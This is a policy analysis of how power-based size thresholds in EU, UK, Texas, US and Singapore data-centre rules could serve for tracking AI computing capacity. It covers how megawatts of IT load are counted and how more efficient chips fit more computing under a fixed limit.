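# Facility-size thresholds in compute reporting rules and rising hardware density

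## Megawatts of IT load and how they are counted

A facility-size threshold is the size above which a law or reporting scheme requires a data centre's operator to register with a public body or send it information. Lawmakers usually set the threshold in electrical power: 500 kilowatts (kW) in the European Union's reporting scheme, and 1 megawatt (MW, or 1,000 kW) in a bill before the UK Parliament. Their concerns were energy efficiency, grid planning and cyber security, but the same registers might also show who holds large amounts of AI computing capacity. A fixed power threshold is awkward for that purpose because newer chips do more computing per watt. A hall that stays just under 1 MW for ten years can end the decade with many times its original computing capacity without its operator ever having to report anything. Even if the hardware doesn't change, "one megawatt" can refer to at least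 five different quantities, and a single hall may be well above the threshold on one of them and well below it on another.

Data centres keep their computing equipment in racks, metal cabinets roughly the size of a wardrobe that hold servers, storage drives and network switches. Servers for AI work contain accelerators, chips that carry out many simple calculations in parallel (Nvidia's graphics processors are the best known). A data hall is a room of racks with shared power and cooling. A building may contain several halls, and a campus may contain several data centres. The IT load of any of these is the electrical power drawn by its servers, storage and network equipment, excluding the power used for cooling, lighting and other building systems.

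FLOP and FLOP/s are easily confused, and neither is a unit of power. FLOP counts the arithmetic operations performed, such as those that go into training a model, while FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware can perform them. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) performs about 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP. The size of a training run is therefore measured in FLOP and the capacity of a data centre in FLOP/s.

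Tracking AI capacity requires knowing who holds it, where it is and how much there is. Names and locations are easy to ask for, and the EU scheme already collects the owner, operator and municipality of each data centre. The amount is harder to establish because the relevant measure is FLOP/s, which can't be read from an electricity meter. But all computing consumes electricity, which is easy to meter, so power serves as a proxy for computing capacity.

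### Definitions in the EU and UK texts

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) covers data centres with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kW (Article 1). Article 2 defines that demand as "the sum of the nominal power demand, in kW" of the network, server and storage equipment installed in the computer rooms, so an operator can calculate it from an equipment inventory. Empty rack positions add nothing, however much power the building could deliver to them. Duplicate power supplies for the building, such as a spare generator or a second feed, also add nothing because they are not network, server or storage equipment. On a plain reading, spare servers do count, since the definition covers all such installed equipment and has no exception for idle machines.

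The report has a separate entry for redundancy, the duplication of components so that one set can take over when another fails. Operators describe it with a standard notation in which N is what the site needs in normal conditions, N+1 adds one spare component, and 2N duplicates the whole set. This lets a regulator distinguish a site with one 1 MW supply from a site with two, even if both have the same installed IT power demand.

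The definition is imprecise because Article 2 does not explain "nominal". The most obvious reading is nameplate power, the maximum figure that a manufacturer prints on the equipment's label, but machines seldom draw that much. Labels can also overstate power when a server has redundant supplies. For example, a server with two 3 kW power supplies, either of which can run the whole machine, has 6 kW of supplies but never draws more than 3 kW. An operator whose inventory totals close to 500 kW therefore has some choice in how to count it.

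National guidance can add to the ambiguity. The Government of Ireland's *Data Centre Energy and Sustainability Performance Reporting Obligations* describes installed IT power as the demand of the server rooms "including the necessary associated equipment", and refers readers to Article 2 for the detail. If an Irish operator took associated equipment to include the cooling units in the room, a hall with 450 kW of servers and 80 kW of cooling would exceed the reporting threshold, although it would fall below it under the Commission's own definition.

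Operators who cannot determine their installed IT power demand may instead report what the Commission calls rated information technology load, which is the maximum IT load that the building's power distribution and environmental control can handle "while providing the desired service availability". Empty racks count in full under this measure because it includes unused capacity. The availability condition excludes duplicate supplies. A hall with two 1.2 MW feeds, installed so that it can keep running if one fails, has a rated load of 1.2 MW, not 2.4 MW. Cooling can also set the limit, so a hall with wiring for 1.2 MW but cooling for 1 MW is rated at 1 MW.

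This fallback appears in the annex on what operators report. The text leaves unclear whether an operator may also use it to decide if the site is above 500 kW. Operators must, however, state which figure they used, and readers of the register need to know this because the two can differ greatly for a new building.

The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), as introduced in November, uses almost the same name for its own measure, "rated IT load", which it defines as the "maximum electrical power available" to run the IT equipment that the data centre houses. From here on, "rated IT load" means the UK measure. Clause 4 sets the threshold at 1 MW for most data centres and 10 MW for enterprise data centres, which their owners run only for their own IT needs.

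The bill is not yet law. The Commons considered Lords amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords were due to consider Commons amendments on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The 1 MW and 10 MW figures seem unchanged so far, since both appear in Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, a briefing for operators from late in the bill's passage.

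The UK definition is ambiguous about how to count a half-empty hall. The word "available" suggests counting the capacity of the supply, so the hall would count at its full size from the start. But the power has to be available for equipment that the data centre houses, and an empty rack holds none. The UK government's policy paper *Data centres*, last updated in March 2026, is closer to the second reading. In it, rated IT load is the power supply to installed IT equipment during normal operation, not the maximum available. Courts would follow the statute rather than a policy paper, and the capacity reading seems more natural. Still, an operator with a large, thinly filled hall could cite the policy paper for the smaller figure.

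Duplicate supplies raise a similar doubt, because the UK text has no equivalent of the Commission's phrase about service availability. Two 1.2 MW feeds are, on one literal reading, 2.4 MW of available power, though it would be odd for Ofcom, the communications regulator that will run the scheme, to insist on that. The commentary on clause 4 in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) repeats the definition without addressing spare feeds or empty racks. Regulations or guidance could settle both points, and the government has promised to work out the technical detail with Ofcom and the industry.

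### Grid connections and power usage effectiveness

Some countries use the site's electricity supply instead. Germany's threshold is based on a data centre's net connected power and is lower than the EU's, according to *EU Reporting Scheme for data centres Explained* (2024), a guide by the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), the operators' trade body. Connected power covers everything the site can draw, including power for cooling and lights. "Net" presumably excludes a second connection that exists only as a backup. Empty racks don't affect the figure, because the connection is the same size whether the hall is empty or full.

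Singapore's new law seems to work in a similar way. Parliament passed a Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*, operations fall under the scheme if they require at least 10 MW of electrical capacity or meet a revenue test. The capacity figure, as the newspaper describes it, does not exclude power for cooling.

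Comparing a threshold in total site power with one in IT load requires the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total site power divided by IT power. At a PUE of 1.3, a site uses another 0.3 kW for cooling, electrical losses and the rest of the building for every kilowatt its computing equipment uses. The EU scheme calculates PUE from energy use over a whole year. Operators meter the total where energy enters the site, before the switchgear that switches between supplies, and they include energy from back-up generators and any fuel used for cooling. They meter the IT share at the uninterruptible power systems, which are battery-backed units that feed the racks, or at the distribution units closer to the racks if the site has none.

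The conversion is then a division:

IT load = site power ÷ PUE

A 1 MW connection supports about 910 kW of IT load at a PUE of 1.1, 770 kW at 1.3, 625 kW at 1.6 and 500 kW at 2.0. The IT load that corresponds to a threshold in connected power therefore rises as cooling improves. An operator who lowers PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 can run a third more computing equipment on the same connection (833 kW instead of 625 kW). If the threshold is set in IT load, the extra equipment counts toward it, whatever power was saved on cooling.

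Dividing grid connection capacity by PUE gives something closer to a ceiling on IT load than an estimate of it. Engineers size a connection for the hottest afternoon of the year, when cooling uses the most power, while PUE in the EU scheme is an annual average. Operators also tend to secure more grid capacity than they need at first, because getting more later is slow. However, IT load can exceed this ceiling at sites that generate their own power. A campus with its own gas turbines may have a modest grid connection and a very large IT load, and a rule based only on the connection would miss most of that load.

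Even the split between IT and cooling load depends partly on how the servers are cooled. A fan inside a server draws its power through the server, so it counts as IT load. A pump outside the rack that sends coolant to the same server counts as cooling. Replacing air-cooled servers with liquid-cooled ones therefore shifts some power from IT load to cooling, even if the computing done stays the same. This effect is small compared with the others in this section, but it could matter for a site near a reporting threshold.

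The remaining option is to use only metered load. Metered peak is the highest IT load over some short interval, and metered average is the year's IT energy divided by 8,760 hours. Empty racks and spare feeds add almost nothing to either figure because they draw almost no power. The EU scheme collects annual IT energy, so anyone with access to an operator's report can calculate the average, but it does not collect the peak. Both figures can understate AI capacity because idle accelerators draw little power, even though their owner could put them to use within a day.

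### A partly filled hall

Suppose a hall has power and cooling for 1.2 MW of IT equipment. The operator has installed equipment with a combined nameplate of 0.9 MW. The highest metered IT load so far is 0.6 MW, and the average IT load is 0.45 MW. The operator sized the grid connection for a full hall at a PUE of 1.3, or 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 MW.

| Way of counting | Figure for this hall | At or above 500 kW? | At or above 1 MW? |
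|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection, whole site | 1.56 MW | Yes | Yes |
| Rated IT load, wording of the UK bill read as capacity | 1.2 MW | Yes | Yes |
| EU fallback figure for the building | 1.2 MW | Yes | Yes |
| Installed IT power demand (EU), from nameplates | 0.9 MW | Yes | No |
| Rated IT load as the UK policy paper describes it | 0.6 to 0.9 MW | Yes | No |
| Metered peak IT load | 0.6 MW | Yes | No |
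| Metered average IT load | 0.45 MW | No | No |

The highest figure is about three and a half times the lowest for the same hardware. The choice of method hardly matters for this hall at a 500 kW threshold, since only the metered average falls below it. At 1 MW, the method determines whether a UK operator who rents out the space has to register. The operator would have to if the bill is read as counting capacity, but not under the policy paper's description. If a bank owned the hall and used it only for its own systems, the threshold would be 10 MW, and all the figures would be well below it.

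The counting method also affects when the hall crosses each threshold as it fills. If each rack has a nameplate of 50 kW, 24 racks fill the hall, and the 0.9 MW now in place is 18 of them. Measured by capacity, the hall is above 1 MW from the day its electricity supply goes live, possibly before the first rack arrives. Measured by installed IT power demand, it reaches 500 kW with the tenth rack and 1 MW with the twentieth. The metered peak has been running at two thirds of nameplate. If that ratio holds, the peak reaches 500 kW with the fifteenth rack but never reaches 1 MW, because a full hall would peak at 0.8 MW. With a higher power density, it takes fewer racks to reach each threshold (at 100 kW each, the fifth rack brings installed demand to 500 kW), but the hall's capacity stays at 1.2 MW.

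Machines rarely all peak at once, so some operators install more of them than the building could supply at full nameplate power. This operator could install 30 racks, with a total nameplate power of 1.5 MW, and still expect a peak of about 1 MW, comfortably within what the hall can supply. Installed IT power demand would then exceed the building's capacity, so a regulator cannot assume that counting installed equipment always gives a smaller figure than counting building capacity.

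If installed IT power demand changes during the year, the European Commission wants operators to report a weighted average. Suppose the hall held 300 kW of equipment from January to September and 900 kW from October. The time-weighted average is 450 kW. The averaging rule applies to the reported figure, and Article 1 names no date on which a site has to be at 500 kW. An operator who used the average to decide whether to report would stay out of that year's register, even with 900 kW in the hall at the end of December. Reports are due by 15 May and cover the previous calendar year, so equipment installed in January 2027 would first appear in the reports due in May 2028, about sixteen months later.

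The UK deadline would be shorter. Operators who meet the threshold become operators of essential services, and the UK government intends to give them three months from that designation to notify Ofcom. A short deadline makes it more important to know when a facility crosses the threshold. Depending on how the threshold is read, that could be the day the power supply goes live or the day a later rack is installed. For a hall that takes two years to fill, the two dates may be more than a year apart.

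### Why regulators count in power

Lawmakers keep choosing power despite this slippage, mostly because the information already exists. Colocation operators run the building while tenants own the computing equipment, and the EU definition lists power, space and cooling among the things these operators sell. Their contracts with tenants and the grid company include figures in kilowatts. The EUDCA guide comes from an industry with an interest in reducing paperwork, but it accepts that the energy indicators should be no problem for operators, who have the data. It objects to the indicators on servers, storage and data traffic because colocation operators would have to report on machines that belong to somebody else.

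The Commission's transition rules support this. For the first reporting period, they let operators omit certain indicators that they could not gather for technical reasons, including total energy, IT energy and most of the water and heat figures. Installed IT power demand was not among these, so the Commission evidently expected every operator to be able to report that number or its fallback, even without meters.

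A regulator can also check an operator's declared power against the grid company's records of what it agreed to supply and what it delivered. Chip inventories have no comparable check, short of asking suppliers or inspecting the data hall.

No single figure has all these advantages. A regulator can know the size of the grid connection and the design capacity of a hall before it opens, because the developer had to settle both to build it. Neither figure shows whether there is any equipment inside. Metered power is the firmest evidence of use, but it is available only once the machines are running. Nameplate totals come closest to describing the equipment itself, but they depend on purchases that the operator or its tenants may make late and change often. The building's design capacity is therefore the better early warning of where large AI capacity could appear. The installed nameplate total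 is a better measure of what a site holds today, provided that the accelerator share is also reported, since 900 kW of disk drives and 900 kW of AI servers otherwise make the same entry.

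## Size thresholds borrowed from energy, grid and security rules

Almost all the thresholds now in use were set to cut wasted electricity, keep hospital and banking systems running, or protect a grid from very large new customers, not to find AI computing capacity. A threshold chosen for one of those purposes may still work for compute oversight. That depends on whether the original purpose concerns the same sites, whether the unit tracks computing equipment, how many sites the threshold captures, and who can change it when hardware improves.

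### How the EU arrived at 500 kW

The EU's reporting scheme implements Directive (EU) 2023/1791, the revised Energy Efficiency Directive. The Commission originally proposed covering data centres with significant energy consumption, without giving a number. The European Parliament's rapporteur, the member responsible for steering the proposal, replaced that phrase with 100 kW of installed IT power, and the final text raised the figure to 500 kW. This history comes from the European Commission's *Reporting requirements on the energy performance and sustainability of data centres* (2023), a preparatory study by the consultancies Viegand Maagøe and COWI. The consultants had also recommended 100 kW, and they kept that recommendation in their report with a note that it did not match the law.

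The study gives detailed reasons for a threshold that lawmakers did not adopt, and records the increase to 500 kW without explaining it. However, its list of rejected alternatives includes a threshold between 250 and 500 kW, which would have focused on the data centres that use the most energy, left out small sites run by non-specialists, and made it easier for national authorities to work out who had to report. Lawmakers probably raised the threshold for these reasons.

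The case for 100 kW was about energy savings. According to figures the consultants cited, 96% of EU data centres were enterprise sites, and the roughly 16,000 enterprise sites above 100 kW used a third of the sector's energy. Small sites also waste the most energy for the computing they do. One project the study cites found an average PUE of 4 to 5 in small data centres, or at least 3 kW of cooling and losses for every kilowatt of computing. They are the first place to look for energy savings, but a poor place to look for AI capacity. Large AI halls tend to be new and efficiently cooled, because their owners pay large electricity bills. Only the largest sites matter for both purposes.

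Stakeholders suggested other designs, including a separate threshold of 1 MW for high-performance computing, the kind of large-scale scientific calculation done on supercomputers. This would have been the only threshold in the scheme to depend on the type of computing. It would also have been more lenient than the general rule, so the machines most like AI clusters would have had the weakest reporting duty. The consultants opposed any special treatment because it would leave gaps in the data.

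Another proposal was to set the threshold in annual energy consumption, as the Directive does elsewhere. The consultants objected that authorities would have to estimate consumption from installed power anyway to find out who was covered. One member state worried that installed power changes whenever equipment does, so a site could move in and out of the scheme. France avoids this in its own building-energy rules by using the floor area of the computer rooms, which rarely changes. That stability is a weakness for AI, because an operator can replace a row of ordinary racks with racks that draw ten times the power without changing the floor area.

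The European Commission's draft follow-up regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…* (March 2026), keeps the 500 kW threshold. Every August from 2027, the EU database would issue each reporting data centre a public label showing how efficiently it uses energy and water. Operators of data centres below 500 kW could join voluntarily, as could operators of unfinished data centres, who would submit the figures they expect to reach after two years of operation. Reports on unfinished data centres would be more useful for AI oversight than those on small ones, because they would give notice of capacity before it exists. But operators who volunteer for a green label are unlikely to be the ones a regulator is worried about missing. The draft would also exempt data centres used exclusively for defence and civil protection, whatever their size.

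The draft is part of a package with the Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to expand Europe's cloud and AI capabilities. The Commission intends to use the sustainability ratings to assess data centres under the new act. These ratings would show how well a site uses power and water, but not how many AI chips it has.

### The server-capacity figure in EU reports

The EU scheme does require one figure about computing itself. Under the European Commission's 2024 regulation, every operator above the threshold reports the "ICT capacity for servers" in place on 31 December. An AI register would also need compute reporting triggered by a power threshold, but the EU figure measures the wrong kind of computing for that purpose.

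The figure comes from the Server Efficiency Rating Tool (SERT), a benchmark that runs small tasks on a server's processors, memory and storage at several levels of load. Manufacturers publish the results under the EU's ecodesign rules for servers. The operator looks up each server's active-state performance (its score while working) and adds up the scores. If a configuration has no published score, the operator can interpolate between published scores, ask the manufacturer, or use a table of scores indexed by CPU part number.

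A CPU's part number gives no information about the accelerators installed beside it. The European Commission's study acknowledged this gap in 2023, stating that graphics processors and other AI hardware were an increasingly important market and "should also be addressed". It predicted that later versions of SERT would help by measuring performance on floating-point arithmetic, the calculations with fractional numbers that AI training depends on. It also noted that manufacturers publish scores only for the lowest and highest configurations of each model, which are not typical of what customers install.

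Two hypothetical halls each have 500 kW of installed equipment. Hall A has 500 ordinary servers that draw 1 kW each, and Hall B has 50 AI servers that draw 10 kW each. Every server has the same two CPUs, but each AI server also has eight accelerators. If the indicator reflects only the CPUs, Hall A's reported capacity is ten times Hall B's, even though Hall B has 400 accelerators and nearly all of the capacity to train AI models.

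The server capacity figure may still be useful when combined with the power figure. Hall B has the same reported power as Hall A but a tenth of the reported server capacity, so a low ratio of capacity to power could identify sites for follow-up. Halls full of disk drives would also have a low ratio, but operators report storage separately, in petabytes, so a regulator could rule many of them out. The Commission did not design the indicators for this, and the ratio would be a rough screen at best.

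Gaps in coverage would make it rougher. Operators have to report capacity only for servers installed since the regulation took effect in June 2024. That matters less for AI than for other uses, because so much AI hardware is recent. More seriously, colocation operators are allowed to extrapolate from servers that account for 90% of their new equipment's power demand. In a site with 5 MW of new servers, the other 10% is 500 kW, enough to include all of Hall B. During the first two reporting periods, colocation operators that lacked data could also report on part of the floor and state the percentage covered. The 2026 draft would make that option permanent.

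Access is also limited, because only the Commission and the national government concerned can see individual sites' reports, and they must keep them confidential. The public sees only national and EU totals and the number of sites in each size category. The top category covers everything above 10 MW, so a 12 MW site and a 1,000 MW campus look the same in the published distribution. The other four categories cover sites below 10 MW, which makes sense for a scheme concerned with small, inefficient sites, but an AI register would need most of its detail above 10 MW.

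### The UK's reasons for 1 MW and 10 MW

The reasons for the UK thresholds are better documented. The November 2025 impact assessment for the UK Parliament's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill compares several options. The government wanted to cover most data centres that serve other organisations without including office server rooms. It estimated that a 1 MW threshold would cover 182 of 224 known sites, or about 81%. It set a higher threshold of 10 MW for enterprise data centres because an outage there mainly affects the owner, who often already has strong internal controls.

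The main alternative was to halve both thresholds, to 0.5 MW and 5 MW, which would have covered about 91% of the market. The assessment rejected this as too great a burden on small sites that posed no strategic risk, and described it as more heavy-handed than the EU's approach. That comparison must be with NIS 2, the EU's cyber security directive, because the EU's energy scheme uses the same 0.5 MW threshold.

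The same size threshold can be reasonable in one law and too burdensome in another because the duties differ. An EU operator with a site above 500 kW fills in a form once a year. A UK operator with a site above 1 MW would have to register with Ofcom, take security measures and report serious incidents, or face penalties. The more duties a law imposes on each site, the fewer small sites it can reasonably include. A register that recorded only who owns the accelerators and how many there are would impose a burden closer to that of the EU form, so its threshold could be lower than the UK's.

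The higher enterprise threshold is hard to justify for AI oversight because it can exempt large AI facilities. Suppose an AI developer builds a 9 MW data centre and uses it only to train its own models. It would probably count as an enterprise data centre and fall outside the scheme, even though it could hold 7,200 accelerators with servers like those in Hall B. By contrast, a colocation site with 1 MW of email servers would have to register. This difference makes sense for cyber resilience, because many businesses would notice if the email servers failed, while a failed training run would mostly harm the developer.

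The bill can also reach sites below the thresholds, but it follows the same logic. Regulators could designate a small data centre as a "critical supplier" if it supplies an essential or digital service and an incident there would be likely to have a significant effect on the economy or daily life. In the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, separately proposed letting Ofcom bring a data centre under the bill "regardless of its rated IT load", with particular regard to its customers and its links to essential services. A training cluster with no outside customers would be unlikely to meet either test.

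Another amendment on the same list, from Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron, would allow ministers to take powers to order the shutdown of data centres or widely used AI systems in an emergency. Operators of data centres used to train or run AI would have to install the equipment needed to obey such an order. The government resisted the amendment, according to Mondaq. If Parliament adopted something like it, officials would need a list of the data centres that train or run AI, which neither of the bill's thresholds would produce. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the government's own AI amendment, tabled on 19 October 2026, as being about understanding how AI-related cyber incidents happen.

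Microsoft wants the bill to exclude data centres that exist to deliver another regulated digital service. Cloud providers are already regulated under the current cyber security rules, and Mondaq notes that many of their data centres could fall under both sets of duties. The exclusion would spare cloud companies from reporting the same operations twice, but their own AI campuses, which include some of the largest sites, might then never appear in Ofcom's register of data centres, whatever their size.

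In *Regulating data centres*, a guide for operators, the law firm Gowling WLG expects secondary legislation to bring the duties into force some time after the bill becomes law, with new codes of practice and a period for operators to prepare.

### Grid, licensing and permitting thresholds

Grid rules use much larger thresholds, and the good ones are based on the physics of the system. In the clearest example, the UK bill also covers companies that remotely control customers' electricity use, for instance by switching car chargers on and off, once they control 300 MW in total. According to the UK Parliament impact assessment, this figure is based on advice from the National Energy System Operator, which keeps reserves in case a large source of power suddenly fails. It advised that losing 300 MW of load at once could destabilise the grid when it is already weak, such as at times of low demand.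 The bill's 1 MW threshold for data centres is not based on a similar calculation of where harm begins. The government chose it to include most of the sites it knew about.

Texas Senate Bill 6 (2025) applies to customers requesting a grid connection of 75 MW or more at a single site. The state wanted to keep its grid reliable and identify speculative requests, since developers often apply in several places for a project they intend to build once. Applicants must therefore disclose any similar request they are pursuing elsewhere in the state. This information would also be useful for AI oversight, because it is available before construction and helps distinguish real projects from duplicates. But the law covers many kinds of large electricity users, and it applies only to new or expanded connections, so it does not require disclosure from data centres that were already connected.

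The best-known US-wide threshold is 100 MW, from the July 2025 presidential order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The order defines a data centre project as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new load dedicated to AI training, inference (running finished models) or related work. It is the only threshold here that mentions AI. Projects above it can qualify for faster permits and other federal support, but the order imposes no general duty to report. Developers therefore have a reason to exceed this threshold, whereas they might prefer to stay below one that triggered reporting. Only large projects that want federal help will come forward, and the order creates no record of the rest.

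Singapore requires a licence for data centre operators that meet either a 10 MW threshold or a revenue test, which is an average of at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore over three years. The Straits Times reports that about two thirds of the country's 70 data centres meet one test or the other. The revenue test suits a law about disruption to customers, but it would not identify a company that uses its data centre for its own research and earns nothing from it locally.

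| Threshold | Original purpose | Unit | Sites captured | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 500 kW | Energy efficiency | Installed IT power demand | Existing and new, any use except defence | European Parliament and Council |
| UK bill, 1 MW and 10 MW | Cyber resilience | Rated IT load | 182 of 224 known sites at 1 MW | Secretary of State, by regulations |
| Texas, 75 MW | Grid reliability | Requested load at one site | New or expanded connections, most uses | State utility commission, downwards |
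| US order, above 100 MW | Faster permits | New load for AI | New AI projects that seek support | The president |

The EU and UK rules differ more in who can revise them than in their thresholds. The EU threshold is in the Directive itself, so the Commission can rewrite the reporting form but cannot change who has to fill it in. The Commission's draft calls for a review by March 2029 and every three years after that. The listed review topics include indicators for the energy performance of computing equipment and outside audits of the data, but not the 500 kW threshold. In the UK, the bill would allow ministers to update the cyber security regulations through secondary legislation, which is much quicker than passing a new act. The UK arrangement is better suited to a compute threshold set in terms of power, which will need to come down as chips improve.

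### How many sites a threshold captures

Worldwide counts of data centres by size are old and uncertain. In 2023, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that there were 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Lowering the threshold from 10 MW to 0.1 MW would therefore have covered about 8 to 90 times as many sites. The construction boom since then has made these estimates out of date, especially the first range.

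Small sites are especially hard to count. The 16,000 enterprise data centres above 100 kW in the European Commission's study exceed Pilz and Heim's lower estimate for the whole world. The study's own figures are also inconsistent. It cites an estimate of about 60,000 enterprise data centres in the EU in 2017, then refers to 16,000 above 100 kW and some 55,000 below, a total of 71,000. These figures come from different studies with different definitions, so some disagreement was inevitable, but a regulator planning a low threshold could not use them to predict how many reports it would receive.

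National counts are newer and better, and the UK figures allow a rough estimate of the capacity below the 1 MW threshold. If the 81% and the 91% in the impact assessment both refer to the same 224 sites, about 22 sites are between 0.5 and 1 MW, with a total capacity of 11 to 22 MW. Operators below 0.5 MW have a combined 3 MW, according to the assessment. That makes 14 to 25 MW below the threshold, about the capacity of one average data centre in Singapore, where 70 sites total 1,600 MW.

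On those numbers, a 1 MW threshold misses very little of today's UK capacity, and lowering it to 0.5 MW would add paperwork but little information. But the estimate covers only the present market and sites the government already knows about. Operators could build below the threshold to avoid registration, and small sites will hold more computing power as chips improve.

Singapore's threshold is ten times the UK's, but it covers a similar share of the market, about two thirds compared with four fifths in the UK. This is because Singapore's data centres are much larger on average, though the revenue test also adds some coverage. A threshold copied from one country to another could cover nearly every site or hardly any.

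Most of the sites in any of these schemes have little to do with AI. They run company databases, websites, payment systems and file storage. This matters more when the list is long. Ofcom could contact all 182 UK sites in a few weeks and ask each whether it has accelerators. An EU-wide list would be far longer, so a regulator would want the reporting form to include that question.

Cryptocurrency mines can draw tens or hundreds of megawatts, well above these thresholds, but bitcoin mining machines can do only one kind of calculation and are useless for AI. Whether a mine counts as a data centre depends on the wording of the rule. The EU formula adds up network, server and storage equipment, and a mine's owner could argue that single-purpose mining machines are none of these. The UK definition covers structures that house and operate IT equipment, which seems broad enough to include mines.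 A mine that hosts other people's machines would then face the 1 MW threshold, and one that runs only its own would face the 10 MW threshold. The Texas rule depends on the size of the load, so it doesn't matter there whether a mine is a data centre. The US permitting order requires the load to be for AI, which excludes mining.

Excluding bitcoin mines from a register altogether would be a mistake, because they have the land, cooling and large grid connections that AI developers find hardest to get quickly. Core Scientific, an American bitcoin miner, began converting sites in 2024 to host AI hardware for the cloud company CoreWeave. A register that recorded only power could show the same number of megawatts before and after such a conversion, even though the site had gone from no AI capacity to a great deal.

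### The case for using existing registers

The strongest argument for borrowing these thresholds is that the reporting systems already exist. The EU database opened in September 2024 and had been through two rounds of reporting by the end of 2025. Operators have accounts, national authorities know how to check the entries, and the definitions have survived consultation with the industry. A separate AI register would mean repeating all of that, including the arguments about what counts as a data centre. In the UK, Ofcom will collect what the government calls "structured information" from operators anyway, and adding a few questions about accelerators would take far less work than passing a new law.

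A fair objection is that the data may be unreliable, because EU operators declare their own figures. The European Commission's study considered independent checks for all operators but rejected them because an auditor costs between 5,000 and 10,000 euros a day, which small sites would struggle to afford. After two rounds of reporting, the Commission now wants the database to run automatic checks and warn users about likely errors. Self-declared data may be good enough for energy statistics, where honest mistakes partly cancel out. But a few operators may want to avoid detection by an AI register, and their entries matter most. Such a register would need audits at least for the largest sites, where the cost would be trivial.

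There is also a legal obstacle to sharing individual reports with an AI safety or security body. The European Commission and national governments hold the reports for energy and sustainability planning and must treat them as commercially confidential. The Commission's regulation allows the reuse of aggregated data for official statistics, but it has no similar provision for passing on a named site's figures, so lawmakers would probably have to add one. Operators who had reported in good faith for an environmental scheme might well object.

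The EU's experience with its own form also suggests that added questions can be hard to keep. The 2024 regulation required operators to report incoming and outgoing data traffic. Many could not measure it, and the European Commission's 2026 draft would drop those indicators because parts of the industry found them difficult to report and the new label would not use them. A question about accelerators could be similarly hard to answer at colocation sites, where the operator may not know what the tenants have installed. The question would be more likely to last if the law gave an authority a specific use for the answer and required the chips' owner to provide it.

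## How much computing a megawatt holds as hardware changes

When a register records only power, the regulator has to estimate computing capacity from it, and the estimate depends heavily on which chips the facility uses. One megawatt of IT load can power about 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s of computing on Nvidia's A100 chips, which went on sale in 2020. It can power nearly five times as much on the racks that Nvidia introduced in 2026.

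### Racks at the threshold and computing below it

The amount of computing that fits under a power threshold depends on the hardware's energy efficiency, measured in FLOP/s per watt. Discussions of denser hardware often confuse this with power density, the power drawn per rack, which determines how many racks fit under the threshold.

Racks at the threshold = threshold ÷ power per rack

Computing at the threshold = threshold × FLOP/s per watt

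Computing per megawatt doesn't depend on power per rack. Suppose an operator has 40 AI servers that draw 10 kW each. Putting them in ten racks instead of 40 quadruples the power per rack, but the servers contain the same chips and still draw 400 kW in total, which is below the EU's 500 kW threshold.

In practice, new racks are both denser and more efficient, so people confuse density with efficiency. The table below separates them, using Nvidia's rated power and dense 16-bit speeds. Dense speeds assume the chip performs every multiplication. Manufacturers often advertise a figure twice as high, for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. Speeds per rack are in PFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s).

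Nvidia sold the A100 and H100 mainly in eight-chip servers with maximum power ratings of 6.5 kW and 10.2 kW, so the table uses an assumed four servers per rack for both. The GB200 and Vera Rubin systems are sold as complete 72-chip racks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that a GB200 server draws 1.53 times as much power as its chips alone, and that switches and other shared IT equipment add another 14%. The table's figures for the first three systems include this 14%, since IT load includes network equipment. For Vera Rubin, Nvidia lists 40,000 chips at a 100 MW site, which is 2.5 kW per chip or 180 kW per rack. The hardware news site Wccftech gives the rack's 16-bit speed as 288 PFLOP/s.

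| System | IT load per rack | Dense 16-bit speed per rack | Whole racks within 500 kW | Whole racks within 1 MW | FLOP/s per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, four servers | 30 kW | 10 PFLOP/s | 16 | 33 | 3.4 × 10^17 |
| H100, four servers | 47 kW | 32 PFLOP/s | 10 | 21 | 6.8 × 10^17 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 151 kW | 180 PFLOP/s | 3 | 6 | 1.2 × 10^18 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 180 kW | 288 PFLOP/s | 2 | 5 | 1.6 × 10^18 |
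| Rubin Ultra NVL576 (announced) | About 600 kW | Unsettled | 0 | 1 | Unsettled |

Rack speed rises 5.7 times from the H100 row to the GB200 row because each rack draws 3.2 times the power and does 1.8 times as much computing per watt. Only the gain per watt lets more computing fit under a fixed megawatt threshold, so using the 5.7 figure would overstate that growth threefold.

The Vera Rubin row is the least certain of the four rows that list speeds. If Nvidia's 100 MW includes cooling, the IT load is smaller and the figure in the last column should be nearer 1.9 × 10^18. But operators can cap the power of their chips to fit more of them on one supply, so a rack's nameplate power could be higher than its share of the site's power. A nameplate of 220 kW would lower the figure to 1.3 × 10^18. The gain over GB200 in 16-bit computing per megawatt is therefore between 10% and 60%.

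Nvidia's next system, Rubin Ultra NVL576, would probably exceed the EU threshold with a single rack. The 576 in its name is the number of pieces of silicon in the rack. A Vera Rubin rack has 144, at about 1.25 kW each, so 576 at the same power per piece would draw 720 kW. Nvidia gave a figure of about 600 kW when it announced the rack in March 2025. The design could still change, as Nvidia's plans often do (it first announced the Vera Rubin rack under the name NVL144).

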